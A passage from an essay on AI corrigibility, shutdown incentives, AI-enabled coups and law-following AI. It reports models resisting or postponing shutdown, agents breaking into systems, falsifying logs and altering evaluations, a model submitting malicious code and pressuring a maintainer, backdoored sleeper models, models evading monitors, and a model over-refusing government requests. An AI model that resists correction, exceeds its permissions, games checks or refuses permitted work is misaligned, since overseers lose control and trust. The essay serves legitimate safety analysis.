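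But the system also loses any incentive to make the shutdown work well. Suppose it is writing software to control machinery on a building site. Writing code that halts the machines when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort. Leaving that code out lowers U_S, but f rises by the same amount, so the system loses nothing and won't make the effort. This breaks the fourth requirement.

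The method can also reward the system for arranging its own shutdown. If the system gets 10 points when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it averages 5 points by watching the toss. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value without a press is then 10, so the compensation after tails is also 10. A more capable system that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every bad result, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements.

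### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that is trying to benefit a person but is unsure what would do so. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose an AI's action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person will allow the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The AI gains by leaving the off switch alone because the decision is then made with better information, as when a landowner waits to learn what the land is worth.

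Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e

When the AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being good, acting is worth 2, and deferring is worth more than that only while e is below 0.4. For any probability p, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). If the AI leans towards acting, deferring is better only while e is less than 1 − p.

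| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

An AI therefore has less incentive to accept correction as it becomes more confident in its own judgment. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds the same pattern, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human can make mistakes, an AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

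Sometimes a confident AI should ignore its off switch. In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red button. But a confident AI can be wrong, and nothing in the model makes it doubt its own confidence. Designers can't solve this by making the AI as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. The game also leaves out other ways for the AI to learn what people want. If it had them, the AI might disable the switch first, use them to learn, and then decide for itself.

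*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in an AI's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown order. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns a person's goals by watching and listening. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. The AI has the right proportions, but a programmer's sign error makes it count the −50 as +54. It therefore calculates that the action is good for either group, and goes ahead even if the person orders it to shut down.

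If the chance of such an error is 10 percent, there is a 5 percent chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5. That is more than anyone could gain, so the person would be better off without the AI. Carey suggests adding a small, separately checked module that obeys a shutdown order whatever the rest of the system calculates. In the example, this makes the AI worth having again. But an AI that knows about the module may avoid situations in which the button works.

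Carey's objection is the most important one for institutions. A shutdown button exists for cases where everything else has failed, so it should work even when the AI has misunderstood people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the game assumes an AI already trying to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

### Later proposals and their gaps

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to avoid the problem by training an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. A "trajectory" is one possible run of the AI, from start to shutdown. The AI would have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, meaning only that it would pick between those at random.

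This makes the AI's preferences incomplete. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to mint without. People often make such choices, though a single scale of value can't represent them. Incompleteness matters because if an AI has complete preferences and is exactly indifferent between a short and a long life, any slight improvement to the long life will make the AI prefer it.

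Thornley illustrates the effect with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It can allow a shutdown, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised the average outcome would resist shutdown. Thornley's AI compares the early outcomes with each other and the late outcomes with each other. It finds that allowing shutdown is better in both comparisons, and it ignores the change in probability. The main attraction of the idea is that the AI allows shutdown even though nobody has corrected its interest in paperclips.

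*Towards shutdownable agents* reports a test on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them to choose at random between the best short and the best long option, then asked them questions in which they could give up points to delay shutdown. The average probability of doing so fell from 62 to 30 percent in one model and from 42 to 23 percent in the other. The result is encouraging because the models had not trained on such questions. But the models were small, the questions were multiple-choice, and the probability remained well above zero.

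An AI that ignores its chances of shutdown may also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, working honestly earns a user $1 now and almost certainly $100 later. Stealing earns $2 now but almost certainly leads to shutdown before the $100 arrives. The AI steals, because $2 is more than $1 if it is shut down early and $102 is more than $101 if it isn't. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it. This is a good answer for a small theft but a poor one for an irreversible act, such as releasing a virus. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the related criticism that the AI treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

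Thorstad objects that such an AI also does less useful work. In a game where it collects coins, it would choose at random between a short game and a long one, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the long one. The loss matters less if people decide how long the AI runs, but then they have to recognise when more time would be useful.

In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes building an AI whose only goal is to keep its principal, the person or group it works for, able to understand and correct it. Any second goal, even a good one, could give the AI a reason to resist some correction. Harms also hopes that a slightly flawed version would help its principal find the flaws. But nobody has defined this goal precisely enough for developers to train a system towards it, and an AI with no other values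 would have no reason of its own to refuse a malicious principal.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The system scores them separately, and no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays bounded, even over many steps and when the system creates other agents, provided the system has learned each objective accurately enough.

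The proviso matters because a mistake in recognising disobedience can defeat the ranking, much as the wrong sign does in Carey's example. If a task is worth 1 point and disobeying a shutdown order loses 100, the system will disobey whenever it estimates less than a 1 percent chance that its act counts as disobedience. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a system modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited period are possible.

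### What companies write into their models

Companies can't wait for a complete theory, so they write down how their models should behave and train the models to follow it. Forethought distinguishes three aims for such training. A value-aligned AI wants to do good, a corrigible one accepts human intervention, and a controlled one can't do serious harm even if it tries. Value alignment and corrigibility can conflict, because an AI with firm moral views may object to losing them.

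Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for both good values and safe acceptance of human oversight, but puts oversight first for now. The stated reason is that training is imperfect, and a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, in which the company's rules outrank instructions from businesses that build on the model, which in turn outrank the user's.

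| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may refuse | Tasks it finds seriously unethical, even if Anthropic asks, as a conscientious objector | Instructions that conflict with higher-ranking rules, such as those against helping to cause catastrophic harm |
| What it may not resist | Legitimate efforts to pause, retrain or shut it down; it may object openly but not lie, sabotage or copy itself elsewhere | Shutdown; it may not treat its own survival or the gathering of resources as a goal |
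| Who can revise the text | Anthropic, which also seeks comments from its models | OpenAI, which also invites comments from the public |

Both texts allow a model to decline a task but not to fight its overseers. This distinction is sensible because a wrongful refusal usually leaves people free to try something else, while a model that successfully resists retraining could make an error permanent. But each company can rewrite its own text, much as Fidesz could amend Hungary's constitution on its own.

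### Do models stop when told to?

Early evidence on whether AI models accept shutdown was alarming. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept solving problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

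Google DeepMind researchers then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether if the instructions included how to shut down, or why people wanted them to. That suggests much of the resistance came from confusion about which instruction took priority. Thorstad also points out that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had continued, so the study can't show how they would behave in a catastrophe.

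Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested seven newer models on more realistic work in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a request to stop at different points in recorded programming jobs, and let the model check whether the request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of standard tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from real developers. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 percent on the second set. Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied on that set.

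Some models confirmed that the request to stop was genuine and carried on anyway. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after such a confirmation. The models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished, and one responded to a warning about its budget by trying to finish faster. But in nearly a fifth of the failures in these sessions, the model agreed to stop and then chose the command for postponing. Ignoring a request is also much milder than disabling an off switch, because the operator can still end the program from outside.

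The models were much more likely to comply when they could check a request. When they couldn't, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23 percent of requests on the second set of tasks and Qwen with 47.5 percent. The researchers also planted fake stop requests in material that the models were reading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one. A model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage, and a suspicious one may ignore its own operator, so operators need a secure way to prove who they are as well as a model that is willing to stop.

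Other limits failed outside the laboratory in July 2026. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR thought they did so mainly to learn how their evaluation scored them. Separately, OpenAI said that five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and change the settings of an evaluation.

In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Asking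 a model about its principles is therefore a poor test of what it will do.

These agents were all pursuing assigned tasks past the limits set on them, and none was refusing an order to shut down. They were closer to the benefits AI that hides false debts than to a machine trying to preserve itself. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their output also mentioned being tested more often, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour had improved. Tests built from real work may help, since outside judges in Biyani and colleagues' study found those based on developers' sessions significantly harder to recognise as tests.

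People can correct an AI system only if they notice what it is doing wrong, and that is getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak confinement in simulated tests, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. These tests measured the models' ability to escape, not whether they would try to without being told. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning, so overseers are losing a source of warnings before they have a full substitute.

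### Keeping the property across successors

An AI that accepts correction today may help to build one that doesn't. Thornley answers that an AI that wants help can easily copy itself, and the copies will be as willing to shut down as the original. To make a different AI that is equally capable, it would have to train one, and then find a way to make the new system do what it wants. Yet a reply to a comment on *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that the preferences Thornley proposes don't guarantee this outcome on their own. If creating new agents looks useful enough for every length of time the AI might run, it will create them. It won't sacrifice anything to delay its shutdown by hiding what it is doing, so the attempt should be easier to spot.

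That offers some reassurance about an AI acting on its own initiative, but companies may deliberately use one model to train a better one. A small risk of losing corrigibility at each generation could then add up. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing on its corrigibility, independently of the others, corrigibility would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. If people caught and repaired nine in ten failures, that chance would rise to about 90 percent. Companies therefore need to test every generation before using it to build the next, and keep the last trusted version ready to use.

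An AI system can also lose its willingness to accept correction without having a successor. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an AI that learns from feedback might receive a correction that makes it less willing to accept later ones. This is a form of entrenchment, and as with constitutions, any change that could weaken acceptance of later changes should face a stricter test than an ordinary update.

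Nobody knows how much effort an AI should put into preserving its own corrigibility. An AI built with utility indifference would make no effort. Soares and colleagues point out that unlimited effort would be wrong too, because the AI might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Whoever holds the controls

A perfectly corrigible AI would accept correction from a dictator as readily as from an elected government. The signature in Biyani and colleagues' tests proves that a request comes from the holder of a key, but not that the holder has any right to it. Forethought expects that the board of whatever project builds superintelligence would by default have the final say over the system's goals. If the system were powerful enough, the board might in effect decide what happened to everyone else.

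Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if someone steals the model or if the company's official decisions amount to extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist shutdown. A usurper gains little from an AI that stops working but could use an obedient one as an army, so it makes sense for an AI to let more people shut it down than give it new tasks.

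Retraining is more dangerous than either. An AI that refuses to help with a coup but accepts any retraining offers little lasting protection, because the plotters can train the refusal out of it. The earlier rule that acting should require many people's consent and stopping only a few people's also applies here. Any one of several independent overseers could pause the system for a limited time, while changing its goals would require most of them to agree. This would also slow honest repairs, and it works only if nobody can copy the model and retrain the copy elsewhere.

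## People and AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

A ruler who wants to abolish elections needs many people's help. Soldiers have to hold the streets, officials issue the orders and engineers keep the networks running, and any of them may refuse. David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan could drive ordinary subjects like animals but had to win over his own guards.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded almost every armed force in the country, but they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia. He went to the parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called the takeover illegal. By that evening a few tank crews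 had moved to protect the building.

The plotters prepared to storm the Russian parliament building on the night of 20 August 1991. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, thought they could take the building but would kill a great many people in the crowd outside, and they refused to attack. Several army commanders stalled. Accounts differ on whether anyone gave a final order, partly because nobody wanted to be responsible for it. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. The next day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

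Conscience was probably only part of the reason. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore succeed by making their victory look certain, and Yeltsin's defiance showed soldiers that it wasn't. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent, and campaigns did much better when members of the security forces changed sides. But soldiers also change sides when they expect a campaign to win, so it is hard to tell how much their defections contributed to its success.

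One refusal may achieve nothing. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in the capital. His superiors replaced him, and the troops went in.

Suppose a takeover needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 90 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 12 percent. If copies of one AI model replace them and all make the same choice, a 90 percent chance that the model obeys gives the takeover a 90 percent chance of getting all the help it needs. The copies also wouldn't change their minds because a politician climbed onto a tank to appeal to them. But a model that reliably refused would refuse everywhere at once, which no army has ever done.

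### How AI could make a coup easier

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power. Davidson discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that leader above everyone else. The leader could do this openly, since each replacement can look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

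Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving that person. If the company used the model to build its successors, the model could pass this loyalty on to them. Armed forces might later deploy a system with a loyalty that nobody in those forces had chosen.

A few people could keep exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, to hack or to design weapons. A company executive with millions of copies of an expert-level AI would no longer need to persuade human experts to join a plot.

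Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Detecting a real hidden loyalty may be harder, because these teams knew to look for something wrong, and plotters whose lives were at risk would have a stronger motive to hide the objective than the researchers did.

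Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose countermeasures for developers and governments. They recommend that developers write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts, and apply the same rules to their own staff. The rules for staff matter because developers often keep test versions of a model that refuse almost nothing, and a plotter with access to one wouldn't have to defeat the public model's safeguards.

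To prevent hidden loyalties, the three recommend outside audits and security strict enough to stop any one person from secretly changing a model. To prevent exclusive access, they want companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and to share strong capabilities with several independent groups. They also want governments to keep any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, to buy AI from several suppliers, and to avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other dangers require it.

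Most of these measures depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A chief executive can cancel an audit, and a president can dismiss an inspector. Adopting the measures early makes sense, while each potential plotter still has to worry that somebody else will seize power first. Even a plotter has reason for caution. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who tried such a coup would have to trust the AI with power and would have few people left to control it. A system with its own goals could then keep that power.

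### How an AI would judge what is lawful

A rule against helping with coups covers only the most extreme orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes a broader rule for AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government. These agents should refuse to break important laws, such as constitutional and criminal law, even if their principals order them to. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their principals. Human agents already work under the broader rule in principle, since the law of agency requires them to obey only lawful instructions.

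Suing or prosecuting people afterwards is a weak substitute for refusal. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of an American prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine as punishment, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI warden deceives the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person and the state is immune. The article therefore proposes that developers or agencies demonstrate that an agent follows the law before it is given such a job. Legislatures could also declare the official acts of untested agents void.

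The agent needs a way to decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading, but an AI with an eccentric theory of the constitution might then act on that theory in thousands of offices. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties it to an existing human authority, but many rules that bind governments never come before a court. The prediction also has to exclude improper influences, so that the agent doesn't treat an act as lawful because it expects to hide the evidence, bribe the judge or obtain a pardon.

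An AI sending out Robodebt notices in late 2017 could have misjudged whether they were lawful if it had tried to predict how a tribunal or court would rule. It would have found the Ombudsman's favourable report but none of the unpublished tribunal rulings against the scheme. It might have reached a better answer by reading the statute.

When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risk and consult human lawyers in hard cases. How much risk it takes should depend on what would happen if it were wrong. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an order is unlawful, and the delay from asking a lawyer would cause a loss of 1 unit. If carrying out an unlawful order would do permanent harm equal to 20 units, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the agent should ask first. If someone could correct the mistake with a loss of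 only 2 units, the expected loss is 0.6, so the agent should go ahead and record its doubts.

Military law makes a similar distinction. In 1956 an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew at Kafr Qasim. They killed nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work and didn't know about the curfew. An Israeli court later held that soldiers must refuse a "manifestly unlawful" order, one that anybody could see is illegal, but that the ordinary presumption of obedience still applies to more doubtful orders. A similar rule for AI would cover orders to carry out massacres or cancel elections, but it would not have covered income averaging.

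Uniform refusal has its own drawbacks. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that someone has to choose whether an AI interprets statutes by their wording or by their purpose, and that every copy will then apply that choice. People also dislike perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as speed limits. If one judge's ruling could redirect every government AI overnight, that judge would face enormous pressure. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country.

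It is also uncertain whether training can make the disposition last. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that capable agents may appear to follow the law during evaluation but break it when oversight weakens. That worry is hard to dismiss after the cyber incidents of July 2026, in which models broke into real systems while doing ordinary assigned tasks.

### When those in power rewrite the law

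In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The government had arrested many of the opposing deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the chamber. An AI that checked only whether a decree had a basis in statute would have helped enforce the laws the cabinet went on to make. *Law-Following AI* concedes that such systems may promote the rule of law in a republic but "rule by law" in an autocracy.

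Having the AI follow the law as it stood when the AI was built would prevent this, but the AI would then keep enforcing the old law's mistakes. In Hungary, Fidesz and Tisza each used a two-thirds majority to change the constitution, so an AI that followed legal procedure would have helped both. An AI that refused to help either party would have blocked Tisza's repairs as well as the damage Fidesz did.

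A law-following AI is only as protective as the rules for changing the law. If abolishing a term limit takes two four-fifths votes in parliament with an election between them, the AI should treat a decree that abolishes it as void. If an ordinary majority can abolish the limit, the AI has no legal ground to object when one does. When the rules for elections or courts are changed, the AI could still apply the old rules until an independent court confirms that the change followed the proper procedure. That gives people time to notice a fraud without giving the AI a permanent veto, though it does little good once the government has captured the court.

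The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If government AI systems had to accept those interpretations, a president could make the systems treat an order as lawful by having a lawyer approve it. But if Congress exempted the systems, it might be intruding on the president's powers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open.

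### Refusing without resisting

An AI that refuses its principals is harder to correct, because it may refuse when it is wrong. An AI that never refuses will serve whoever controls it. Designers can choose among several positions in between:

| What the AI does with an order it judges unlawful | If it is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | The unlawful act goes ahead | Nothing is lost |
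| Declines, but accepts shutdown and retraining | Plotters have to find other help or retrain it | People do the task another way and fix the model |
| Declines and accepts shutdown, but retraining needs several bodies' consent | Plotters also have to capture those bodies | The repair takes longer |
| Declines and reports the order to an outside body | Somebody with authority may learn of the plot in time | The AI exposes secrets and accuses innocent people |
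| Sabotages the operation or locks its operators out | It may stop a plot that has other helpers | People lose control of a mistaken system |

Because plots are rare, AI systems have a strong reason to decline suspicious orders rather than sabotage them. Suppose a government's AI systems receive a million orders, one of which is part of a real coup. If they wrongly suspect one legitimate order in 10,000, they will raise about 100 false alarms. Officials can find another way to do those 100 tasks if the systems only decline them, but systems that respond with sabotage will attack the government they serve about 100 times without cause.

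Of these options, the best starting point is for an AI to refuse unlawful orders but accept being shut down, as Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude, as long as retraining it requires the consent of several bodies. A duty to report such orders is more attractive for AI systems used by governments than for those used by private users, provided that a legislature names the recipient and the AI can't choose one. Reporting helps because an inspector who learns of 50 refusals in a week can start investigating, while an unreported refusal stops only one act.

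An AI system also has to keep refusing when someone repeats an unlawful order. A human officer remembers refusing, but a plotter can restart a model so that it has no memory of the refusal, then reword the request. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87 percent. Operators should therefore keep a record of refused orders, and the people who give the orders should not be able to erase it.

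### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who may set limits on military AI. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

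In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted assurances on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, or perhaps invoke a law compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

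Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally made the designation under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and instead said it did not trust the company, citing Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

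On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems, although Lin blocked the wider ban on its use by federal agencies and the order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

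On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should control a model's refusals

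The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can dismiss a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

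Another worry is that an army can't easily tell from outside whether a model's training contains a published safety rule, an honest mistake or a hidden loyalty. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. But the difficulty of inspecting models is a reason to audit every supplier's, including those of companies that accept all the Pentagon's terms.

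Part of Anthropic's case is that a developer knows how its model fails. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic also argues that the appeals ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). "All lawful uses" also has a gap, because the Pentagon itself would usually decide what is lawful.

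A law-following AI would have narrowed the dispute without ending it. It could have accepted every lawful use and still refused to spy on Americans illegally. Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, also ruled out some lawful uses, because the company thought the law was out of date. Congress could settle the remaining disagreement by writing limits on both into statute. The limits would then apply to every supplier rather than depending on one company's policy.

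Until Congress does so, one company's refusal has much the same effect as Xu Qinxian's, because the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers. If five suppliers each have an even and independent chance of refusing a particular use, all five will refuse only about 3 percent of the time. Some of their employees might object too. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

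A government should be free to drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But punishing the supplier beyond that gives every other company a reason not to refuse government demands, including an order to help with a coup. Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, observes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

Katsas fears that a model might stop in the middle of an operation. To reduce that risk, developers should tell the military in advance what a model will refuse, let the military test those refusals, and train the model to decline a task at the start where possible. A commander who learns during an exercise that a model won't choose human targets can plan around the refusal instead of discovering it in battle, when soldiers could die as a result.

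## Limits on handing decisions to AI for good

A commander who knows which orders a model will refuse can keep people ready to make those decisions. Most organisations are tempted not to, because AI will make almost any decision they give it, often faster and more cheaply than their staff. Whether they can later regain control of a decision depends on what they handed over.

An agency automates a task when software does the work but a person still decides. For example, a program might add up someone's income while a caseworker judges whether that person owes a debt. The agency delegates authority when the software decides but people can still overrule it or withdraw its authority. The delegation is irreversible if nobody can take the authority back, by law or in practice. The largest irreversible delegation would be a handover, in which ultimate control over society's direction passes from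 people to AI systems.

These cases can gradually turn into one another without anyone deciding on the change. When a caseworker approves each debt in ten seconds, the software is really making the decision, even though the caseworker officially makes it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, warns that if a person can't effectively revoke a delegation, it starts to look like a transfer of the account.

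### A test for taking authority back

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that people lose control by giving it away, one delegation at a time. Under its definition, an organisation controls an AI system only if some identifiable person can notice when the system goes seriously wrong, object, halt it and undo what it did, and will face consequences for failing to act. This is a good test of whether a delegation can be revoked.

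| Question | Good evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone detect a serious problem? | Activity logs that the AI can't edit, and staff with time to read them | The AI falsifies its own logs, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 |
| Can someone challenge the decision? | A count of decisions that changed after an objection | Managers record the objection after they have already acted |
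| Can someone stop the system? | A named person with the authority, and the date of the last test | The person reports to whoever wants the system to continue |
| Can someone reverse the result? | A successful trial of restoring the records or repaying the money | The system deleted the backups along with the database |

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether anyone has used the stop or tested it with an independent observer present. As an example of an unused power, they cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Frequent stops aren't necessarily good either, since they may mean that problems keep getting through earlier checks.

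Stopping an AI agent doesn't undo what it has done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses someone's place in a queue, which no button can restore once the queue has moved on. People can undo an action only if the designers made the system save what is needed to reverse it. A person should have to approve any action that can't be undone before the agent takes it.

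A delegation can also remain legally binding after it is cancelled. If a company presents an AI agent as authorised to buy for it and later withdraws that authority, under common law it may still have to honour purchases from sellers who didn't know about the withdrawal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that ordinary notices are too slow for an agent that deals with many sellers at machine speed. It proposes digital credentials that every seller must check. Cancelling an agent's credential would also cancel those of any agents working under it.

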